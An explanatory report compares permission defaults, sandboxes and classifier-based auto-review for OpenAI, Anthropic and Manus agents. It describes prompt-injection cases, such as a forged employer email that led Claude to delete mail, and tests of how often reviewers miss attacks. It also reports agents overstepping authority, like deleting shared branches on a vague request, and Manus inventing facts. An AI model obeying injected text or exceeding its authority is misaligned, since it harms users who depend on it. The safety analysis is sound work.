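- It blocked 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. About one in ten of these actions would have gone ahead.

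Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for people reviewing the same cases, so auto-review could be better or worse than a tired programmer. They found that attackers could sometimes mislead it. Auto-review also checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it doesn't protect against harmful changes the agent makes inside the sandbox.

Auto-review is optional. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the user as the default reviewer. In the desktop app, the permissions menu shows auto-review and full access only after the user enables each one in the settings, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide.

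OpenAI (2026) reported in May 2026 that its own employees used Codex with auto-review on and without the option of full access. Codex could reach expected network destinations, needed approval for unfamiliar ones, and could not reach some sites, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Employees could not override the rules administrators enforced. Because of auto-review, they approved fewer actions themselves than customers do by default, but unlike individual customers, they could not remove the sandbox.

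### Workspace agents

In April 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of cloud work to office jobs. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then shares. One pulls data every Friday, makes charts and writes a report. Another researches potential customers, drafts emails to them and updates the sales records. The agents can run on a schedule or respond to requests in Slack, the workplace messaging app. They began as a research preview for Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans and later became generally available on all of these except Teachers.

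The person who builds a workspace agent can relax its default approvals, and using the agent in Slack creates a further problem with permissions. In ChatGPT, the agent can often use the account of whoever is asking, but in Slack it generally uses a shared connection or one the builder set up. OpenAI explains that Slack cannot pause a run for each person to log in. An employee might therefore get information from the agent that their own account would not show them.

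Administrators can limit this by deciding who may publish agents with shared connections or use agents in Slack. They can also suspend an agent or restrict the details of an action across the workspace, for example by letting agents send email only to company addresses. They can see more than they could with ChatGPT agent, whose compliance logs contained conversations but not individual actions. The logs for workspace agents include a trace of every run.

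OpenAI switched off memory for ChatGPT agent but brought it back for workspace agents. OpenAI keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, which should limit what a successful attack can extract.

### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, with a new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can stay with a project for hours, dividing it into smaller steps and completing them on its own. The Decoder found it hard to tell what was new, since ChatGPT or Codex already had many of the features. The availability was new, however, as OpenAI offered Work on desktop to every plan, including Free, on the first day. The web and mobile versions went to paid plans over several days.

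Scheduled Tasks let Work run an assignment once, repeat it at set times, start it when an event occurs, or watch for changes. On desktop, Work can also use the computer in the background, clicking, typing and moving files in the user's apps. A Scheduled Task can include these actions, so the agent can operate the user's computer while they are away.

The desktop app uses Codex's permission system. By default, Work can edit files and run routine commands in its workspace, but it asks before doing anything more, including using the internet. OpenAI designed these prompts for programmers, so the default gives less protection to someone preparing a budget, who may not know how to judge a command.

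OpenAI also presented auto-review as an extra check on important actions involving connected tools, to prevent leaks of sensitive information. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI reported that auto-review blocked every attempt to extract protected data during red teaming, including attacks the reviewer had not seen in training. This result covers only data theft, and in April the reviewer had been weaker on overeager actions.

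### From public pages to signed-in accounts in seven weeks

On the web and on phones, Work uses a cloud browser on a separate computer, as Operator did. At first it was more limited than Operator. It could not sign in to websites, accept credentials or complete payments, according to OpenAI's original help page. If a site required any of these, the task stopped.

On August 25, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers use the cloud browser on some websites that require a login. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* suggest using it to sign up for a utility plan or check medical costs on an insurer's site. The agent could now also complete reservations and payments after asking for confirmation.

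Users now enter passwords in a sign-in form instead of through takeover, which remains available when the agent gets stuck. The form passes the password to the browser without showing it to the model, and a separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The login lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so later tasks can use the same account.

Work's cloud browser keeps running after the user closes their computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, and doesn't mention anything like watch mode. This is probably OpenAI's largest step toward letting an agent act unattended in signed-in accounts, because nobody has to watch what it does between confirmations.

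OpenAI added one new prompt. By default, the agent asks before it visits each new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. With either choice, the agent still asks for separate confirmation before consequential actions.

### Tasks that an email can start

The August update also let Scheduled Tasks respond directly to new Gmail and Slack messages and to activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For instance, a user could have the agent draft next steps whenever a client sent feedback.

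Event triggers can let people other than the user start an agent. If a task responds to every new email, anyone who knows the address can start a run and write some of the text the agent will read, which creates an opportunity for prompt injection. Users can reduce the risk by limiting the trigger to certain senders or subjects. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, so the daily limit adds no restriction beyond the hourly one.

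If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, as ChatGPT agent did at checkout. But according to OpenAI's help page, sending a message or changing outside data only "may require approval", depending on the permissions for each app. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may also create a task automatically, a weekly summary that the user can pause or delete.

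In September OpenAI added monitoring for its new GPT-6 Astra model. The monitoring system looks for signs that an agent has misinterpreted its instructions and can pause or stop the conversation for the user to review. By November, the *ChatGPT Work* product page listed GPT-6 as the model behind Work.

### Defaults and administrators' controls

The table shows Work's main defaults in the fall of 2026 and who can change them. The entries for organizations come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

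| Feature | Default | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| New websites in the cloud browser | Agent asks first | User can allow safe-looking sites or all sites |
| Payments and bookings in the cloud browser | Agent asks first | Allowing a website does not remove the prompt |
| Files and commands on desktop | Free use of the workspace; agent asks before going further | User can enable auto-review or full access unless an administrator forbids it |
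| Event-triggered tasks | Available on Plus and Pro; off for Enterprise and Edu | Administrators can turn them on |
| Work for Enterprise and Edu members | On | Administrators can turn it off, including for particular roles |

OpenAI reversed its default for organizations within a year. Enterprise owners had to opt in to ChatGPT agent, but since July 2026 they have had to opt out of Work if they don't want it. OpenAI has been more careful with individual features. Computer History, for example, records an employee's activity in selected apps only after an administrator allows the feature and the employee chooses to use it.

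In September OpenAI gave Enterprise administrators more control over the desktop app. They can allow or block particular websites and apps, restrict uploads and downloads, decide whether employees may use auto-review, and set how long an approval for a website lasts. That month OpenAI also introduced team tasks, which several employees maintain together and which can run on a schedule or a trigger. The account that the administrator connects determines what a team task can reach, regardless of who wrote the task's instructions.

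Individual subscribers have no administrator to set limits. A Plus user can have Work respond to every incoming email, while an Enterprise employee can't create the same task until an administrator allows it.

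## Claude: from approval of each action to automated review

Anthropic released its first agent technology, *computer use*, as a public beta on October 22, 2024, three months before Operator. It was a tool for developers rather than a finished product. Claude looked at screenshots and replied with mouse and keyboard commands, which the developer's software carried out on a computer the developer provided (Willison, 2024, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*).

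This left most of the safeguards to developers. Anthropic provided a demo that ran in an isolated container, but developers could connect Claude to a different system. In its documentation, Anthropic advised them to use a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), keep passwords away from the model, and limit it to approved websites. It also advised having a person confirm decisions with real consequences, such as payments. Its sample code stopped the agent after ten rounds by default, but only to prevent unexpected costs.

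Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company released computer use in such an unfinished state. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, where people generally manage 70% to 75%. Anthropic judged it better to deal with the safety problems while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe than to add computer use to a more dangerous model later. The first problem emerged quickly, when Rehberger, the researcher who later obtained Operator's system prompt, showed that a web page could get Claude to download and launch a file simply by including an instruction to do so.

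Anthropic later added classifiers, models that sort content into categories, to check the screenshots for prompt injection. If the classifiers found a likely attack, they steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation. Developers whose products ran without a user present could ask Anthropic to turn this off.

### Claude Code's two extremes

Claude Code, released in February 2025 as a finished agent, works in a programmer's terminal on the programmer's own files. At launch, it could read the project freely by default, but it asked before editing a file or running a command, except for a few harmless commands such as one that displays text.

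Users who disliked the permission prompts could turn them off by starting Claude Code with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". In October 2025, Freitag, a developer and security specialist, described four modes: the default, a planning mode that changed nothing, a mode that accepted file edits automatically, and the full bypass.

That month Anthropic added the optional sandbox that cut the number of prompts by 84%. It also released Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a cloud sandbox. According to Anthropic, the user's GitHub login never enters this sandbox. A separate program holds the login and attaches it only after checking that the agent is sending code to the intended place. This keeps a hijacked agent from stealing the login, though the agent could still write bad code.

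Anthropic also disclosed more about Claude Code than any other developer in the AI Agent Index did about its agent. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information in eight safety fields for each of 30 agents. Only Claude Code had information in all eight, while Manus had it in one. Claude Code was also one of four agents with a system card covering the agent, not just its model. This is good evidence of openness, which is one of the outside signs of caution, but the information in a field can be unfavorable, and Claude Code was among the eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. The Index also stops at the end of 2025, before Anthropic replaced the strict default.

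### Claude for Chrome and Cowork

In August 2025 Anthropic began piloting Claude as a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers to Max, a plan that costs $100 or $200 a month. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the default settings let users choose which websites Claude could access and required Claude to ask before high-risk actions such as making a purchase, publishing content or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services, adult sites and pirated content. Users could opt in to an experimental "autonomous mode" that kept only certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

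At launch, Anthropic reported that 23.6% of the 123 prompt injections it tested in autonomous mode had succeeded before it added new defenses. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The new defenses lowered the success rate to 11.2%, which Anthropic gave as a reason to keep the pilot small.

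Willison (2025) admired Anthropic's candor but expected the approach to fail. He objected that site permissions and confirmations leave security decisions to ordinary users, who can't reasonably be expected to make them well.

By mid-2026 Anthropic reported an attack success rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8. The extension had probably become much safer since the pilot, but the tests had changed, so the two rates don't show by how much. Anthropic also relaxed its limit on financial sites, which Claude could now visit with the user's permission.

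Cowork, launched in January 2026, brought Claude Code's way of working to people who don't program. A user could hand over a folder of receipts and ask for a spreadsheet of expenses, or queue several tasks for Claude to work on in parallel. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it began as a research preview for Max subscribers with Macs. Anthropic extended access to the cheaper Pro plan on January 16 and to its Team and Enterprise plans a week later.

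By default, Claude could open only the folders and connected services that the user had chosen, and it asked before "significant actions", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). It could also delete files if told to, and Anthropic warned that it might misread an instruction. Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine on the user's Mac, as Duke University (2026) explained after a task there failed midway. This helps protect the rest of the computer, but the files most at risk from a misread instruction are those in the folders the user has shared. Anthropic has since tightened the default for deletions, and promises on its current product page, *Claude Cowork*, that deleting anything needs the user's approval.

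### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic added an auto mode to Claude Code, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It began as a research preview on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the old default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that users could not start a large task under it and walk away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case the new setting is meant to catch. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, and some are kept on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that looked old. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

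Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which auto mode now handles an action like this:

1. **Permission rules.** Claude Code checks the rules that the user or an administrator has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
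2. **Routine actions.** Listing the branches only reads information, so it goes ahead. So do edits to files in the project folder, except for certain protected files.
3. **The classifier.** Almost everything else, including the command to delete the branches, goes to a second model. This model sees what the user wrote and what Claude is trying to do, but Claude Code removes Claude's explanations and the contents of files and web pages. Claude therefore can't argue for its own action, and an attacker's planted text can't reach the classifier directly.
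4. **Allow or block.** The classifier would block this deletion, because the request was vague and nobody could undo the result. Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. A general reply such as "you can delete branches" isn't enough to lift the block, since the user has to name the specific branches.
5. **Hard denials.** The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside site, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
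6. **Return to manual approval.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages to save time. A fast check gave a yes or no and leaned toward blocking. The model then reasoned in writing only about the actions the fast check had flagged. A separate scanner looked for prompt injection in whatever Claude read and added a warning if it found any.

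If the classifier gives no answer, Claude Code blocks the action. The classifier also enforces instructions that a user writes in the conversation, such as "don't push", which means that Claude shouldn't send code to the server. But it rereads the conversation each time to find them, so an instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

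In March, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached either limit. Now it blocks the action and lets Claude continue with the rest of the task. Unattended runs start in manual mode by default, so Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval.

Anthropic has also changed what the classifier blocks. The original list had more than 20 rules, one of which stopped Claude from sending code directly to a project's main branch. The documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action, including starting another agent without safeguards, but Claude can now send code to the main branch, subject to checks on the content. "Auto mode" can therefore allow different actions in different products, or in the same product six months apart.

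### Anthropic's case against the prompt

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first. Current versions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's settings for U.S. health-privacy law. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team users.

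Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the change as improving both safety and convenience. Its argument starts from *approval fatigue*, the tendency of people who see many prompts to stop reading them. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that they pay attention to some questions. The difference is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because even attentive users would reject more plans than commands. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

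The evidence that users avoided the prompts altogether is stronger. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic then tested what the remaining prompts achieved. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. The totals it published are enough to work out the full comparison:

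| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Together, the two safeguards would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than auto mode did alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

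Anthropic also examined real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

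Two outside companies attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included some attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to the first set.

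Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. This is limited evidence that auto mode's classifier stops attacks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all of them without it. With all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks on those models succeeded. The same test gives clearer evidence for the automated review in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on the model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on.

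### How far the comparisons go

The experiment with testers is the strongest part of the case because both sides judged the same commands. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, and a programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to finish a session on a stranger's project. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The figure for working programmers could well be two or three times 13.6% and still be far below 89%.

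It matters more that the commands were clearly dangerous, because auto mode has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user meant. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic didn't repeat this test in the August results, and it gave no figure for how people would do on the same 52 actions.

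The flagged sessions are weaker evidence. The percentages describe only sessions that Anthropic's systems had already picked out, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. Auto mode's advantage would disappear if its sessions were flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic didn't publish the share it flagged in each mode.

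Users also chose their own mode in May and June, when auto mode was still optional. Anthropic had told them to review actions themselves on high-stakes systems. If they did so, manual sessions would include more work in which a mistake destroys something valuable, and would look worse even if users reviewed every action well. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which biases the comparison in the other direction by giving each session more chances to go wrong. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm per hour of work or per finished task.

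Anthropic's customer evidence has similar problems. *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of session transcripts from one team at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as proof that the classifier is useful. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, which the figure doesn't count separately.

### Criticism from outside

The earliest independent test found much larger gaps. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which files or systems the agent could touch, or how risky the work was. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. Among the actions it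 reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since they chose hard cases and Anthropic used cases from everyday work. Anthropic had said that it lets project edits through because programmers can review and reverse them with version control. This is a good reason for source code but a poor one for files that control a running system, where an edit may do damage before anyone reviews it. The study dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier and its rules several times since.

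Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that automated review is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he noted that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. His main worry was a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of project setup. The install command would look reasonable, and the classifier can't check what the package does. Later that month, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that worked in three or four out of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that auto mode wasn't immune to attack, despite zero successes in 720 test attempts. The 72 test scenarios were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep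 adjusting.

Willison preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic had taken much the same position a few weeks earlier. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company argues that safety depends on fixed limits on file access, network access and code execution, and that prompts and model-based safeguards aren't enough alone. Auto mode is a model-based safeguard, though it can work together with Claude Code's sandbox. At the March launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but users had to set up the isolation themselves, whereas OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox by default.

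Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users to keep reviewing sensitive operations. To follow that advice, users have to notice which operations are sensitive, even though the mode is designed so that they don't have to watch.

### Autonomy, safety or both

Auto mode gave Claude Code more autonomy. Under the old default, it stopped for approval at almost every command. In auto mode, it can work for hours and return to the user only when it gets stuck, which puts it between L4, where the user approves important actions, and L5, where the user only observes. "You can now run Claude and actually walk away," said Sid Chaudhary, head of product at the software company Intempt (InfoQ, 2026). Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without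 asking clarifying questions, so it removes some useful conversation along with the permission prompts.

Auto mode's effect on safety depends on what each user did before. The testers caught 13.6% of harmful attempts (*c* in the formula for expected harm), while auto mode caught 89% on the same commands. The share that gets through therefore falls from 86.4% to 11%, so Claude could do almost eight times as much work before the expected harm returned to its old level. The improvement is even larger for people who had bypassed every check, because their *c* was close to zero.

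A careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, however, would do better than auto mode, which missed 17% in the March test. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for such a person. Few users may be that careful by their 50th prompt of the day, but those who are tend to work on systems where mistakes do the most harm.

The way Anthropic changed the default also limits the benefit. Anthropic moved people who had never chosen a mode to auto mode. People who had set the bypass as their default kept it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. The new default therefore reaches the users with the most to gain, those who had turned prompts off, less reliably than it reaches users who were still seeing them.

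The testers' results also cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that confirmations in Operator reduced risk by 90%. For that to be true, users would have had to catch about 98% of the bad actions they were asked to confirm. The testers caught 13.6%, and at that rate confirmations would have prevented about 13% of the harm. Operator's users probably did much better, because it asked less often and about everyday things such as groceries, but they are unlikely to have caught 98%.

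The kind of action also matters for the October change. Anthropic notes in its announcement that its figures all come from Claude Code. Most people who use Claude's other apps aren't programmers, and they work with documents, calendars and messages. They may be worse than programmers at judging a command but better at noticing that an email is going to the wrong client. They also can't use version control to take back an email that Claude has sent.

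## Manus: unattended work on a cloud computer

Less than two months after OpenAI released Operator, the Chinese-founded startup Butterfly Effect launched Manus, an agent that needed much less of the user's attention. The agent, whose name the company now also uses, did research, analyzed files, wrote code and built websites on a cloud computer. According to United Nations University, users could close their own devices while it worked, and it notified them when the results were ready.

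Manus launched by invitation only in March 2025. Co-founder Yichao Ji called it "truly autonomous", Fortune (2025) reported. In the launch video, he also presented it as a possible glimpse of artificial general intelligence, according to The Standard's *Debut of Manus AI digital assistant from China causes stir*. In December, Amazon (2025), which supplies Manus with cloud services, was still advertising it as the world's first fully autonomous AI agent.

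Feng and colleagues, however, placed Manus at L4, one level short of full autonomy.

Manus's closed beta may have reflected caution, but the company was also short of capacity and might have had to limit access anyway. It told TechCrunch, in a statement that BGR reprinted, that the beta was meant to stress-test the system and find problems. Globeistan's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus* reproduces MIT Technology Review's account of a test that ran into crashes and server overload.

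### A separate computer for every task

In *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, Tizkova describes how Manus handled a request. A planner agent divided it into subtasks, and executor agents carried these out with 27 tools for browsing, running commands and editing files. They worked in a virtual machine that Manus created for the task with software from E2B, Tizkova's employer. Manus had first tried Docker, a lighter form of isolation, but it took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked some functions of a full operating system. An E2B machine started in about 0.15 seconds and let the agent install whatever programs it needed.

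A user could, for example, upload a compressed folder of several hundred PDFs and ask for a spreadsheet. The agent would unpack the folder, extract the data from each file and assemble the table inside the virtual machine. When browsing the web, the model received a page's visible text, a screenshot, and a second screenshot with boxes around everything it could click. Manus took the code for communicating with the browser from the open-source project Browser Use, but did not use that project's agent.

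ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context* (2025) summarizes a talk in which a Manus co-founder said that an average task took 30 to 50 steps. Asking for approval at every step would have interrupted the user that many times. The co-founder said that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had to ask before each action because a mistake could break the user's computer. Manus didn't have that reason to ask because its mistakes happened on a disposable cloud computer.

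Manus's founders had also watched people who couldn't program use Cursor. These users kept clicking "accept" without reading the code and looked only at the result, so the founders designed a product that showed people the result and seldom asked them to approve the steps. Anthropic later found much the same habit among Claude Code users and handed most approvals to a second model.

Users could still follow those steps through a window called "Manus's Computer", which showed the agent's screen, and a to-do list that changed as the work progressed. They could step in at any time. The agent could also pause the virtual machine when it needed an answer, a password or help with a CAPTCHA, so a task could wait for an absent user instead of failing.

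### What the sandbox protects

In January 2026 Manus published a fuller description of its sandbox. The agent has complete control of the virtual machine and can format its disk, which lets it work with "minimal permission constraints". Any damage stays inside the machine, and Manus replaces any machine that breaks beyond repair. Manus may delete the machine after 7 days of inactivity for free users, or 21 for Pro subscribers, and restore only the most important files if the user comes back.

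This protects the user's laptop well, but the sandbox still holds the files the user uploads and sometimes tokens, which are digital keys to other services. It also has a network connection, which the agent needs for research. A prompt injection could in principle make the agent send the files and tokens to an attacker. In the cloud, Codex and Claude Code both keep such tokens away from the agent, and Codex also works offline by default. Those restrictions suit a coding agent better than they would suit one that mainly browses.

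A collaborator invited to a task can have the agent open any file in the sandbox, while someone who receives a shared link sees only the conversation and the finished work. Manus switches off connectors, its links to outside accounts, as soon as a task has collaborators.

### Habits inherited from Claude and Qwen

At launch, Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models that Manus had fine-tuned, or trained further, for its own purposes. The company spent $1 million on Claude in the first two weeks.

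The co-founder said that the team chose Claude because it kept going, while other models they tried stopped after one to three rounds because they treated the information they had as enough. The co-founder also credited Anthropic's alignment work on using computers and browsers. Part of Manus's ability to work unattended therefore came from Anthropic's training. Some of its refusals and check-ins with the user probably did too, although nobody has published a test that separates the effects of that training from those of Manus's own instructions and fine-tuning.

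Manus made its own decision about whether its agent should question users before starting a task. OpenAI's deep research asked users five or six questions first, and the Manus team disagreed about whether this was helpful. Some wanted the agent to start right away. The company decided to let each user teach the agent their preference with an instruction such as "next time, confirm the details with me first", which Manus would store and follow in later tasks. By default, the agent evidently started work without asking questions unless the user had requested them.

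The mix of models has since changed. Manus now names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its suppliers in its Transparency Hub, a page on its safety practices. In September 2026 the company introduced Manus Flex, which lets customers connect their own API key, according to the list of announcements accompanying Manus (2026). Two customers may get agents that differ in when they check with the user, depending on which models their keys give access to.

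### Logins, payments and messages

Manus doesn't appear to have published any rules in March 2025 on what its agent had to ask before logging in, making a payment or sending a message. The agent could not yet complete purchases, so payments hardly came up. The co-founder mentioned this limit in the 2025 talk and suggested it might be gone in three months.

Manus's clearest rules are in an undated Transparency Hub announcement of Cloud Browser, the feature that lets the agent work on websites where the user has an account. They closely resemble Operator's. The user has to take over to enter passwords or payment details, and Manus doesn't collect what they type. The agent must get the user's explicit approval before "any major action", such as placing an order or sending an email. The announcement doesn't mention a watch mode or a list of tasks the agent should refuse.

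Manus' *Cloud Browser*, the guide to the same feature, doesn't mention the rule that the agent must get approval before it sends or buys something. It does tell users they will need to take over for CAPTCHAs, text-message codes and other login checks. In one of its examples, Manus drafts LinkedIn replies for the user to review. In another, the user simply tells it to post an announcement to the company's Twitter and LinkedIn accounts. Manus may well ask before posting, but a customer who read only the guide wouldn't know.

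With the user's consent, Manus encrypts and stores cookies and other login data, then loads them into the sandbox for later tasks. The guide recommends logging in to Gmail, Notion or LinkedIn ahead of time so that the agent can work without interruption. OpenAI gave the opposite advice for Atlas. Manus users can delete all their saved logins at once, but open tasks may stay logged in.

### How much help it needed

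MIT Technology Review's reporter gave Manus three tasks and found that it worked best with frequent guidance. When the reporter asked for notable journalists covering Chinese technology, Manus returned five names and five honorable mentions, with details for only some of them. It produced a list of 30 after the reporter insisted that it be thorough. Paywalls and CAPTCHAs also limited its access. The reporter could take over to solve the CAPTCHAs, but many news sites still blocked the agent.

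In a search for New York apartments, the reporter asked for "some kind of outdoor space". Manus took this to mean a private terrace or balcony and ruled out everything else. A question at the start would have clarified what the reporter meant. The third job was to find 50 candidates for the magazine's list of young innovators. After about three hours, Manus returned three full profiles.

These failures are a drawback of unattended execution that confirmation prompts don't address. Manus's rules required no approval for the apartment search because it was harmless. If each step had a 1% chance (an invented rate) of a wrong turn that a watching user would have corrected, a 40-step task would have a 33% chance of containing at least one. A watching user could correct it within a minute, but one who had closed the laptop wouldn't find out until the finished work arrived, possibly hours later.

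Other tests had mixed results. A reviewer for United Nations University asked for a critical analysis of Meta's Llama 4 model, left to get coffee and found a detailed report about 15 minutes later. In TechCrunch's tests, according to BGR, Manus failed to reserve a restaurant table, and an attempt to build a game ended in an error after half an hour. The failed reservation is more telling, because most people would expect an agent advertised as fully autonomous to manage one.

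Manus could also fill a gap with something false. heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* describes a request for a strategy for digital sovereignty, a country's or organization's control over its own technology. The result was acceptable overall, but Manus had made up a connection to Covid that no longer applied in 2025. The sandbox doesn't protect against this, because the harm occurs outside it, when somebody relies on the document. Manus might have avoided the mistake by asking the user which circumstances still applied. But an agent asks only if it detects that it lacks information, and models often fail to detect this.

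### One safety field out of eight

Manus had public information in only one of the AI Agent Index's eight safety fields, so customers and researchers could check very little of the company's safety work in 2025. Manus may have done safety work that it didn't publish. It runs each task in its own virtual machine, which is a substantial safeguard even if the company publishes nothing else.

The missing test results matter most where Manus's rules resemble OpenAI's. Both companies required approval before an order, but OpenAI also published Operator's confirmation recall. The Transparency Hub gives neither that figure for Manus nor the rate at which prompt injections succeed, so Manus could be better than Operator at following its rule or much worse.

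The Hub describes measures against misuse, including classifiers, blocklists and human review of flagged content. These are meant to catch customers who break the terms of service, not errors by the agent, such as emailing the wrong person. Since the Index closed at the end of 2025, Manus has published considerably more about its sandbox and permissions. Most of this material explains to users how the product should behave, without results from tests of whether it does.

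### Into the user's browser and computer

In the 2025 talk, the co-founder rejected suggestions that Manus should run on users' own machines, but the company reversed that position within about a year of the launch.

| Where Manus works | What it can reach | When the user has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Browser (by November 2025) | Websites where the user has logged in | To log in or enter payment details, and to approve major actions |
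| Browser Operator (November 2025) | The user's own browser, with its existing logins | Once per task, to grant access |
| My Computer (March 2026) | Chosen folders and the programs on the computer | Before every command, unless the user picks "Always Allow" |
| Manus Studio (September 2026) | The same, plus apps that Manus operates on screen | When an automatic reviewer leaves a decision to the user, and before Manus first uses an app |

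Browser Operator is an extension that works in a separate tab. It uses the user's normal internet address and existing login, so websites are less likely to demand a CAPTCHA or block the agent, which had been a problem in the press tests. The user can take over by clicking into the tab or stop the task by closing it. Manus asks for authorization at the start of each task, but its guide doesn't describe further approval for particular actions.

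Manus recommends using the customer's own browser for banking tasks, such as downloading a month's statements, but also advises caution with financial accounts. It leaves more of this decision to the customer than OpenAI did with Operator's watch mode or Anthropic did when it first released Claude for Chrome.

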